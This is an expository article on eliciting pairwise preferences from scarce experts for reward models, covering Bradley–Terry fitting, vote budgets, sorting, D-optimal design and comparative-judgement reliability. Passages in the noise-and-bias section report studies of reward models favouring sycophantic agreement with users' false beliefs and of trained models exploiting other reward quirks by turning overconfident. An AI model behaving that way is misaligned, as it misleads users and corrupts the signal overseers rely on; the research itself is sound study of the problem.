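# Designing pairwise preference elicitation for scarce expert annotators

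## From an expert's choice to a reward model

In pairwise preference elicitation, a person sees two items and picks the better one. Developers of language models use it to assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether a legal memo is sound or a treatment plan is sensible. They fit a reward model to these choices so that it can score any single item. They then use the scores to train another model to produce higher-scoring outputs, or to select the best of its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

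A comparison by an ordinary annotator costs little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, reports that each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, provides useful figures for specialists. It is a benchmark that OpenAI built to measure how well AI systems do professional work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. The professionals who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by a human expert and some by a model. They judged which piece better met the request and wrote down why.

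Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages, though Patwardhan and colleagues think the true market cost of such people is higher. Doing the task took 404 minutes, so judging the work took about a quarter as long as producing it. They drew three samples from each model for each task and had three graders judge each sample. Evaluating one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or about two thousand expert hours. GDPval measures models rather than training them, but a reward model learns from the same kind of data, an expert's choice between two pieces of work.

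The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues measured this by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores H₁ and H₂ is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, averaged over the graders of each sample and then over samples. Agreement is 1 if two graders give the same verdict, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. On this measure, the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time, excluding 12 tasks it could not grade reliably.

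Because of the half credit for ties, very different rates of identical verdicts could produce the 71%. Experts would score 71% if they gave identical verdicts on 71% of occasions and opposite ones on the rest, or if they gave identical verdicts on only 42% of occasions and one of them called a tie on the other 58%. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56%.

The agreement rate also depends on the question raters are asked. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, human raters decided whether a piece of work met an objective pass-or-fail criterion, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. By the same formula, they agreed 99.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement in GDPval arose because "Which is better?" let graders also consider structure, style and relevance, as they often did.

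### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the gaps or the predictions. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The formula doesn't allow for ties, but extended versions of the model do.

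To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the expert in fact chose. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose a physician compares two discharge summaries, which the reward model currently scores at 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that A wins with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the physician picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the physician picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to the probability the model gave the other outcome, which is 0.31 if A wins and 0.69 if B wins. With a step size of 0.5, choosing A moves the scores to about 1.36 and 0.25, while choosing B moves them to about 0.86 and 0.75, which almost closes the gap. The surprising choice moves the scores more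 than twice as far as the expected one, which is one reason one expert's mistake can distort the model when there are few comparisons.

The reward model that produces the two scores is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with a single output. Training adjusts the model's internal weights rather than setting each score separately, so a verdict on two discharge summaries also shifts the scores of similar summaries. Without this effect, a few hundred comparisons would be of no use for scoring new work.

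If many experts judge the same pair and 70% prefer A, the loss is smallest when the gap is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The fitted gap therefore also reflects how divided the judges were. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes one interpretation, in which each label is a random draw from a population's preferences and the 30% who chose B made no mistake. In the other interpretation, A is better and the 30% are wrong. The loss is the same in both, but accuracy calculations, such as those below, make sense only in the second.

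### Noise and bias

If a pharmacist sometimes misreads a dose and picks the wrong winner, but the mistakes don't consistently favour one side, they are noise. Over many comparisons, such mistakes don't change the order of the items, but they do shrink the fitted gaps between them. If 10% of verdicts flip at random, a pair that careful experts would split 90 to 10 comes out 82 to 18, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

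Collecting more comparisons does not, however, remove bias. Suppose that experts choose the longer of two equally good reports 55% of the time. The loss is then smallest when the reward model scores the longer report log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. With a thousand more comparisons from the same experts, the model would estimate that 0.20 more precisely, but the preference for length would remain part of the reward.

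A slight lean in the experts' choices can become the model's usual behaviour if the developer optimises hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mechanism for a different habit, favouring answers that agree with a user's false belief. It assumes unlimited comparisons, so noise plays no part. In the idealised form of RLHF it analyses, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. The same formula applies to the length example. If a model originally writes the long version half of the time, and the two versions differ only by the 0.20 in reward, then at β = 1 the trained model writes the long version 55% of the time, as often as the experts preferred it. At β = 5 the share is 73%, and at β = 10 it is 88%.

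According to Shapira and colleagues, only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer can make the reward favour agreement. The effect depends on the log-odds of judges preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, so judges can lean towards agreement on most pairs without the reward doing the same. If they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the tenth outweighs the other nine and the reward on average favours correction. The average can mislead where the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' preferences badly.

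To test this, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model generate several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. They also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question judges the answers, because a judge who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. This would apply to projects that ask specialists both to write the questions and to compare the answers.

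Correcting one bias in a reward model afterwards can lead the language model trained on it to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a public reward model whose score they had reduced with a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had both stayed at their starting level. Penalising length had shifted training towards another feature that the reward model favoured. Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published methods for removing these biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. This is a good argument for designing the comparisons to keep bias out in the first place.

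### What 71% agreement implies

How accurate are experts who agree 71% of the time? A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that two experts are each right with probability a and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this agreement rate to 0.71 gives an accuracy of a ≈ 0.82. The same assumptions give GDPval's automated grader an accuracy of about 0.74, so a five-point difference in agreement corresponds to a difference of about eight points in accuracy.

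This is an illustration, not a measurement of GDPval's graders, partly because GDPval counts two graders who both call a tie as in full agreement, though neither has named a winner. Difficulty also varies from pair to pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works through a case with normally distributed scores, in which the share of correct labels rises from about 67% to 84% as the annotators get better or the answers get further apart in quality. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which of the two caused the rise. In GDPval, too, agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. If difficulty varies, 0.82 is an upper limit on the experts' average accuracy. In the extreme case where all experts are right on 42% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 58%, they still agree 71% of the time, but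 their average accuracy is only 71%.

Shared errors distort the calculation more. Suppose that on one pair in ten a common habit leads both experts to the wrong answer, perhaps because the worse report has the better layout. They always agree on those pairs, so for overall agreement to be 71%, each must be right on about 80% of the other pairs, which puts overall accuracy at about 72%. GDPval's graders could have shared errors of this kind because the blinding was imperfect. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Graders who recognised a machine's work and marked it down for that would have made the same errors.

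### New pairs or second opinions

A project with 100 expert hours, at one hour per comparison, can collect one verdict on each of 100 pairs, or second and third verdicts on fewer pairs. If each verdict is right with probability a = 0.82 and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.914. Collecting three verdicts per pair therefore cuts the error rate from 18% to just under 9%, but reduces the number of pairs from 100 to 33.

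| Plan for 100 hours | Pairs with a verdict | Chance that a verdict is right | Expected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 100 | 82% | 18 |
| Three votes per pair | 33 | 91% | 3 |
| Two votes, and a third only if they differ | about 43 | 91% | 4 |
| Two votes, dropping the pair if they differ | about 35 | 95% | 2 |

Anyone who wants majority verdicts should hold back the third vote until the first two differ. It gives the same error rate as three votes throughout and covers about ten more pairs. Dropping the pairs on which experts differ leaves the cleanest labels, but those pairs are likely to be the close ones, and the reward model then never sees them. (A project can also remove single outlying votes, as NVIDIA's team did for its HelpSteer preference data.)

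For training a reward model, collecting single votes on many pairs is usually better than collecting repeated votes on fewer pairs. The model fits one function to all the pairs, so right verdicts on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one, which does some of the averaging that repeated votes would do. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that, for classifiers trained with their algorithm, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if the annotators' quality exceeds a threshold. They tested the algorithm on images in two experiments, one with simulated annotators and one with real crowd workers. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion labels. Extra labels on an item helped, the second less than the first, but in a simulation with 15 budget settings, spreading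 a fixed budget across items always did better than concentrating it, and the difference was significant in 14 of them. Neither work used experts or pairwise comparisons, so the result applies here by analogy.

Small budgets seem to favour quantity more generally. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), good labels cost $1 each and weak ones $0.10, and the task was to fine-tune a language model to answer questions with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best up to a budget of $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. But the extra labels have to add something new. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the hand-checked starting set of *Skywork-Reward-V2* brought almost no improvement.

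Second opinions do little to reduce bias, and a majority vote can make it worse. The experts in the earlier example choose the longer of two equally good reports 55% of the time. A majority of three such experts chooses it 57.5% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority verdicts learns a length bonus of 0.30, compared with 0.20 from single votes. Entering the three votes as separate comparisons avoids this increase. Extra votes also don't help on pairs so close that each expert chooses at random.

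Still, a project cannot measure how far its experts agree unless it repeats some pairs. Repeating 20 pairs takes a fifth of a 100-hour budget, and if the true agreement is 71%, the resulting estimate still has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The need for repetition can be far greater when the aim is to compare finished systems rather than train one. In an example from *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which uses data on the safety of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis allowed for each rater's consistent habits across items. That is too many for a budget of 100 expert hours.

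## Eye specialists comparing retinal images

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. Doctors decide whether to treat it partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the blood vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* explains that doctors use "pre-plus" for vessels that look abnormal, but not enough for plus disease. The vessels' width and twisting vary continuously, so each doctor has to decide where one category ends and the next begins.

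In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues asked six specialists, each with at least ten years' experience of the disease, to label 34 images as normal, pre-plus or plus. The specialists also compared the images in pairs and picked the more severe one in each pair. The average weighted kappa between two specialists' labels was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rankings computed from their comparisons had an average correlation of 0.84.

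A companion paper by Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, under the same main title, explains the disagreement on labels. Eight specialists classified the images, and the researchers ordered the images by average severity. Each specialist switched from one label to the next at a characteristic point in that order. Suppose one doctor calls an image plus disease from a severity of 5 out of 10, and another only from 7. They will label an image of severity 6 differently, but both will say it looks worse than an image of severity 4. In effect, each doctor adds a personal constant to every severity, and the constant cancels when the doctor compares two images. Doctors may still order two images differently if they disagree about what counts as severe, for example if one looks mainly at vessel width and the other at twisting.

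The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 exaggerates the benefit of comparing images, because the two numbers are different statistics and because a ranking averages out noise by pooling many comparisons of each image, whereas a label is a single judgement. The 34 images were also hard to diagnose. Individual specialists matched the reference diagnosis on only 29 to 79% of them, compared with 80 to 94% of a second set of 100 images. On that second set, rankings from comparisons by experts and non-experts had an average correlation of 0.97.

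The labels also contained more information than the low kappa suggests. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues averaged the specialists' labels for each image, the resulting order correlated at 0.92 with the order from comparisons. Averaging over several experts evens out differences in their cut points, so a project with several experts per item might do well enough with ratings. *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) reports that online crowd workers' ratings often did about as well as their comparisons and took far fewer tasks.

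*Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* (Al-Roubaie, 2026) reports a pilot in which one junior clinician graded 90 photographs on a five-point scale and also compared 3,000 pairs of them, doing each task twice. In both rounds of direct grading, the clinician misplaced the cut point between healthy and diseased, and called all 90 eyes diseased, including the ten healthy ones. The comparisons correctly separated eight of the ten healthy eyes from the diseased ones in the first round and all ten in the second.

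This is weak evidence, partly because there was only one grader and ten healthy eyes. The clinician also compared all 3,000 pairs of photographs with different grades but none of the 1,005 pairs with the same grade, which are probably the hardest. A project that did not already know the grades could not have left those pairs out. Al-Roubaie also doesn't explain how the ranking was used to classify eyes as healthy or diseased, which requires a cut-off that comparisons alone cannot supply. Al-Roubaie credits comparisons with greater consistency between rounds, but only direct grading classified the same eyes as healthy or diseased both times.

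### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

A set of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 images. Experts rarely judge every pair, but they did for the 100 images of retinopathy of prematurity. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) reports that five experts supplied 29,705 comparisons of these pairs. At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, one expert would need about two and a half years of full-time work to compare each pair once.

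Sorting takes far fewer comparisons, because if A looks worse than B and B worse than C, the expert doesn't need to compare A with C. Merge sort starts with lists of one image each and joins them in pairs, round by round. To join two ordered lists, the expert repeatedly compares the mildest remaining image in each, and the milder one goes next into the joined list, until one list is empty. Each round takes fewer than n comparisons for n images, and 100 images need seven rounds, because seven doublings take a list from 1 to 128. The total is therefore below 700, consistent with the bound of n⌈log₂ n⌉ in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026). No method that relies only on the answers can guarantee the right order with fewer than 525 comparisons, because there are 100! possible orders and no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that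 remain.

Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, tried this with people. Their software runs a sorting algorithm and shows the annotator a pair whenever the algorithm needs a comparison. Two imaging technicians, one with 8 years' experience and one with 1.5, ranked 50 brain scans by how much the patient's movement had blurred them. Comparing every pair took 1,225 judgements, while sorting took 206 for one technician and 211 for the other. The more experienced technician spent longer on each pair when sorting, 3.2 seconds against 1.2, but still finished in 11 minutes instead of 25. Jang and colleagues suggest that the prospect of 1,225 pairs made the technicians hurry. Sorting also tends to show pairs that are closer in the ranking, which may take longer to judge.

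The technicians agreed slightly better after sorting. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical values, was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for all pairs. The design may have helped to produce this result. The technicians could answer "no difference", both started from the same order of images, and the algorithm leaves tied images in their starting order. Two people who called the same images equal would therefore have ranked them identically without judging which was worse. For the other methods, Jang and colleagues removed this effect by shuffling the images before computing agreement, but they could not do so for the sort. (Adaptive selection can inflate reliability in another way, which the section on examiners takes up.)

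Later systems use a model to order the easy pairs. In *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025), an image-and-text model first puts the images in a rough order, and people compare only the pairs whose order is uncertain. Annotators needed 467 comparisons to order 100 photographs of faces by age, compared with 582 using ordinary sorting. Three experts also rated the quality of 30 retinal images. Their intraclass correlation was 0.75 with categories, 0.89 with sorting and 0.94 with the model's help. But raters who share a model's answers will agree on those answers whether or not they are right, so the increase from 0.89 to 0.94 is weak evidence of greater accuracy. Its successor, *Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026), needed an average of 400 human comparisons for 100 images. The five people who tested it on retinal images were computer vision specialists, not eye specialists.

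### What one wrong answer does to a sort

Efficient sorting algorithms are vulnerable to mistakes because they skip any comparison whose result can be inferred from earlier answers. As *TSSort* (2016) points out, this leaves them no way to detect a wrong answer.

*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) analyzes how wrong comparisons affect a ranking produced by Quicksort. This method picks one image as a pivot, compares every other image with it to form a milder and a more severe group, and repeats the procedure inside each group. Suppose the pivot is the 50th mildest of 100 images and the doctor wrongly calls the 60th milder than the pivot. The 60th image goes into the milder group and stays there, because the method never compares images across groups. If the doctor makes no other mistake, it ends up in 50th place, ten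 places too mild, and the ten images that should have ranked below it each move one place toward the severe end, for a total displacement of 20 places.

Maystre and Grossglauser proved that the total error in the images' positions is at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the wrongly compared images. Confusing two neighbours therefore adds at most two places to the total, while confusing the 5th image with the 95th can add up to 180. Under the Bradley–Terry model, experts rarely confuse images that far apart, so a single sort still produces an order close to the true one. However, a doctor may click on the wrong image by accident in any pair, no matter how far apart the two images rank.

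Their remedy is to sort the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, discard the rankings, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers collected. In a test with 100 kinds of sushi and answers drawn from a real survey, this matched the accuracy of much slower statistical methods once the first sort was complete, after just under 1,000 comparisons. In a simulation with 6,120 animated images, repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

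In the study by Jang and colleagues, a single sort of 30 scans took 105 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, a project with 100 expert hours could not complete even one such sort, let alone repeat it. It has to choose individual pairs carefully, which requires a measure of how much information a comparison provides.

### The information in one comparison

Let d be the reward gap between two images, where the score now stands for severity, and let p = σ(d) be the Bradley–Terry probability that the doctor picks the first. Write y = 1 if the doctor does so and y = 0 if not. The log-likelihood of the answer is

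y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to d is y − p, which is the difference between the answer and the prediction. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the average of the squared slope. With probability p the slope is 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p it is −p, so

information = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

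After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The last column of the table shows how many comparisons this formula gives for a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Chance of the likelier answer | Information p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 38 |
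| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 226 |

One comparison at a gap of 0 gives as much information as 14 comparisons at a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, the doctor gives the expected answer 98% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 5.

Experts should not always see the closest pair. Maystre and Grossglauser tested the rule of always choosing that pair, known as uncertainty sampling, on the sushi data. Its rankings got worse as the budget grew, because the rule kept selecting a few items that were almost impossible to tell apart. The formula p(1 − p) gives the information about one gap, but project designers also have to consider whether that gap is worth knowing and whether earlier comparisons have already revealed it.

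### D-optimal design

D-optimal design accounts for what earlier comparisons have covered. It needs a list of measurements, or features, for each image. Guo and colleagues described each image of retinopathy of prematurity by 156 numbers, including statistics on the curvature, width and twisting of the vessels. The model scores an image by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If x_i and x_j are the feature lists of two images and β is the list of weights, the reward gap is β·(x_i − x_j). The model therefore uses only the pair's feature difference, z = x_i − x_j.

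The method keeps an information matrix A, which records the directions in feature space that the data already cover:

A = λI + Σ xxᵀ + Σ zzᵀ

The first sum runs over images that already have a category label and the second over the pairs chosen so far. The term λI, a small number on the diagonal, makes the matrix invertible at the start. The larger the determinant of A, the smaller the range of weights that would still fit the data. The selection then goes as follows:

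1. Compute z for every candidate pair.
2. Compute g = zᵀA⁻¹z for each. Adding the pair would multiply the determinant by 1 + g.
3. Choose the pair with the largest g and add its zzᵀ to A.
4. Go back to step 2 until the budget is used up.

Suppose there are only two features, width and twisting, and A starts as the identity matrix. Pair P differs by 6 in width, pair Q by 5 in width, and pair R by 2 in twisting. Adding P would multiply the determinant by 37, Q by 26 and R by 5, so the method chooses P. After P is added, Q would multiply the determinant by only 1 + 25/37 ≈ 1.7, while R would still multiply it by 5, so the method chooses R next, even though R's two images differ less than Q's.

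Choosing the best pair at each step may not produce the best set, but it guarantees at least 63% of the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. Because no step uses the doctor's answers, a project can choose the whole batch in advance and send it to several experts at once, which it could not do with a sort.

This convenience comes from leaving out p(1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a pair is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, but p depends on the weights, which are still unknown. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by approximating the logistic model with a linear one, in which every comparison is equally noisy. The determinant then grows most for pairs with large feature differences, which may have obvious answers.

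Suppose that one unit of width adds one point of severity. The images in pair P then have a reward gap of 6, and the doctor's answer is 99.8% predictable. With p(1 − p) included, P carries 0.09 units of information about the weight of width, about a fifth of the 0.42 carried by a pair that differs by 2. Without p(1 − p), P would appear to carry nine times as much as that pair, since 6² = 36 and 2² = 4. Two images of equal width would give no information about this weight, even though their p(1 − p) could be at its maximum of 0.25. In this one-feature example, the most informative gap is about 2.4, where the doctor gives the likelier answer 92% of the time. A large difference in a feature that barely affects severity is not a problem, because the answer is still uncertain.

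### How D-optimal design performed

Guo and colleagues tested the method on comparisons that people had already made. On the retinal data, they revealed the category labels of 30 images, let each selection rule choose from 1,770 pairs, trained a model on the answers, and tested it on images it had not seen. D-optimal design beat random selection at every budget they tried. They also tested two rules that take p(1 − p) into account by estimating the weights first. One, based on Fisher information, sometimes predicted better than D-optimal design but took 100 to 1,000 times as long to run. The other, entropy, picks the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict and ignores overlap between them; it ran quickly but predicted less well. A rule based on mutual information also sometimes predicted better, but was so slow that they ran it only for budgets of up to 12 comparisons.

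These results don't show how much the missing p(1 − p) matters, because the Fisher rule also differs from D-optimal design in what it optimises. The advantage over random pairs also depends on how many weights must be estimated. D-optimal design gave the best predictions on the sushi data and on film ratings from Netflix. On a second set of film ratings, with only ten features per film, it beat random selection only for budgets below 100 comparisons. With ten weights to estimate, 100 random pairs probably cover every direction well enough.

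*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues, 2024) uses one selection rule to account for both the noise in the answer and the model's uncertainty about the weights. In several ordering tasks with human annotators, the rule needed fewer comparisons than earlier selection rules and methods that ignore features, and it was better at ordering new items. Unlike the D-optimal batch, it relies on answers already given, so the experts' early mistakes can affect which pairs they see later.

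## Examiners comparing student essays

Examination boards have tried adaptive selection on a larger scale. Examiners following the same mark scheme often give the same essay different marks. In comparative judgement, examiners instead compare pairs of students' work, and the board fits Bradley–Terry scores to their decisions. The adaptive form selects pairs with similar estimated scores, because comparing them provides more information.

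The English examination board AQA tested the adaptive form on 564 geography essays about managing river floods. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) report in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* that 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of the 158,766 possible pairs. Each essay appeared in about 12.5 comparisons, and the median judgement took 133 seconds. The reported reliability of the scores was 0.97. When examiners had marked a similar question in the ordinary way, the correlation between their marks was 0.59.

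The software paired essays at random in the first round. In the second and third, it paired essays with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fourth round on, it estimated every essay's score from the verdicts so far and paired essays whose scores were close. It also reused the second essay of each pair in the judge's next pair, so the judge had only one new essay to read. Projects whose experts read long documents could reuse documents in the same way, although an impression formed in one comparison may affect the next.

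The judges who taught only younger students, apparently just two people, agreed less with the other judges than those who taught at the level of the exam did. The seven judges briefed by telephone for about 40 minutes were as consistent as the 16 who attended a training day.

### Scale separation reliability

The figure of 0.97 is a scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between essays rather than noise:

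reliability = (observed variance of scores − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

In the AQA study, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.96, so their variance was 24.6. The typical standard error was 0.81, which gives a mean squared error of 0.66. The reliability is therefore (24.6 − 0.66)/24.6 = 0.97.

Both quantities come from the same verdicts. Anything that stretches the scores without increasing the standard errors to match raises the reliability, even if the scores are no closer to the truth. A standard deviation of 4.96 is suspiciously large. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, put the typical standard deviation at 1.5 to 3.5. A value of 4.96 implies that an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99.3% of the time, and that the best essay would beat the worst at odds of about 12 billion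 to one.

The scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. Noise in the marks explains part of this. If the marks and scores measured the same quality, with reliabilities of 0.59 (as for the similar question) and 0.97, the expected correlation would be √(0.59 × 0.97) = 0.76. For the correlation to fall to 0.63, the scores' reliability would have to be about 0.67. But judges and markers may have valued different things. Whitehouse and Pollitt note that several judges commented on the strength of a student's argument, although the word "argument" doesn't appear in the mark scheme.

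### How adaptive selection stretches the scores

Suppose eight essays are equally good and the judge decides every comparison by tossing a coin. The true variance of the scores is then zero.

1. In the first round, the software pairs the essays at random, and four of them win by luck.
2. In the second round, winners meet winners and losers meet losers. Two essays now have two wins, four have one, and two have none.
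3. In the third round, the two unbeaten essays meet, as do the two without a win. One essay ends with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none.

Random pairing would on average produce the same numbers of wins, but against different opponents. In the Bradley–Terry model, beating an essay that has won raises the score more than beating one that has lost. Giving every essay an extra half win and half loss against an imaginary average essay keeps the scores finite. The essay with three wins then scores about 2.5, rather than the 1.9 it would get against average opponents. Luck alone gives the eight scores a variance of about 2, compared with 1.1 if all the opponents had been average.

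A comparison between the top and bottom essays could correct this. The bottom essay would win half the time, and when it did, the two scores would move much closer together. But their estimated gap is now about 5, so a rule that selects close pairs won't match them. It will give the top essay another opponent near the top, and the top essay's next lucky win will raise its score further.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that the same set of verdicts gives the same fitted scores whether a rule or chance chose the pairs. The bias arises because adaptive selection increases the chance of getting verdicts that lead to extreme scores.

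Computerised tests that adapt to the student avoid the problem because their designers fix the difficulty of each question beforehand, by testing it on hundreds of other students. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, applied the same idea to comparisons. They first scored a reference set of work using non-adaptive pairs, then compared each new piece only with reference pieces of similar quality, whose scores stayed fixed. This took fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing, with no loss of accuracy and no stretching. But their reference sets contained 140 and 200 pieces, too many for a project that can buy only 100 comparisons.

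### Simulations and a test with real examiners

In 2015, Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to warn that adaptive sessions can overstate reliability. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report that scale separation reliability could exceed 0.8 even when the verdicts were random. Random verdicts carry no information about quality, so their true reliability is zero. Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations did not represent real judging.

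*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) therefore tested the method on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam taken at 16 in England. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. The selection rule started with random pairs and gradually moved towards the most informative ones. Sixteen other examiners judged random pairs of the same essays, with about 13 comparisons per essay.

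The first group also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, which pairs every essay with every other. The researchers dropped one judge who had spent an average of one second per comparison. Because this design had no rule for selecting pairs, the spread of the 20 scores indicated how far the adaptive session had stretched the scale. The adaptive session's reported reliability was 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction. Random pairing gave 0.72. These are the published figures; the 2017 abstract gives 0.82 for the corrected reliability and 0.70 for random pairing.

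Even after correction, the adaptive session is more reliable, but its scores were no better at predicting other results. Vitello and Bramley found that the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with marks given by the exam's Principal Examiner. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found the same for the students' results in other English assessments. These correlations come from fewer than 130 students and two different groups of judges, so the small advantage of random pairs may be chance. But a real gain in reliability from 0.72 to 0.97 should have given the adaptive scores noticeably higher correlations.

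Benton and Gallacher also tested whether the examiners needed to compare the essays. Seventeen other examiners had marked all 150 essays in the usual way. For each random pair, Benton and Gallacher took the marks that one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. Scores fitted to these artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from real ones. As with the eye specialists' averaged labels, ratings combined from several judges did about as well as comparisons. The advantage of comparative judgement is speed, since comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes, while marking one took roughly 7 minutes by the examiners' own estimates.

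### The software makers' reply

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, recounts the dispute from the side of the method's developers, who came to accept Bramley's criticism. One reason was a test with the International Baccalaureate in which two separate teams judged the same essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the two rankings are equally reliable, the correlation between them also estimates that reliability, and the stretching of scores cannot inflate it in the same way. In two earlier studies of mathematics assessment, the correlations had been 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliabilities of around 0.9.

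Rangel-Smith and Lynch then investigated the algorithm for the software company. According to Kimbell, their simulations showed the most inflation in the first ten rounds and where judges discriminated poorly between pieces of work. The original algorithm had aimed for pairs with an estimated gap of 0.67, where the better piece wins two times out of three. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5. They also advised against trusting the reliability figure before round 15 with a minimum gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a minimum of 2.5.

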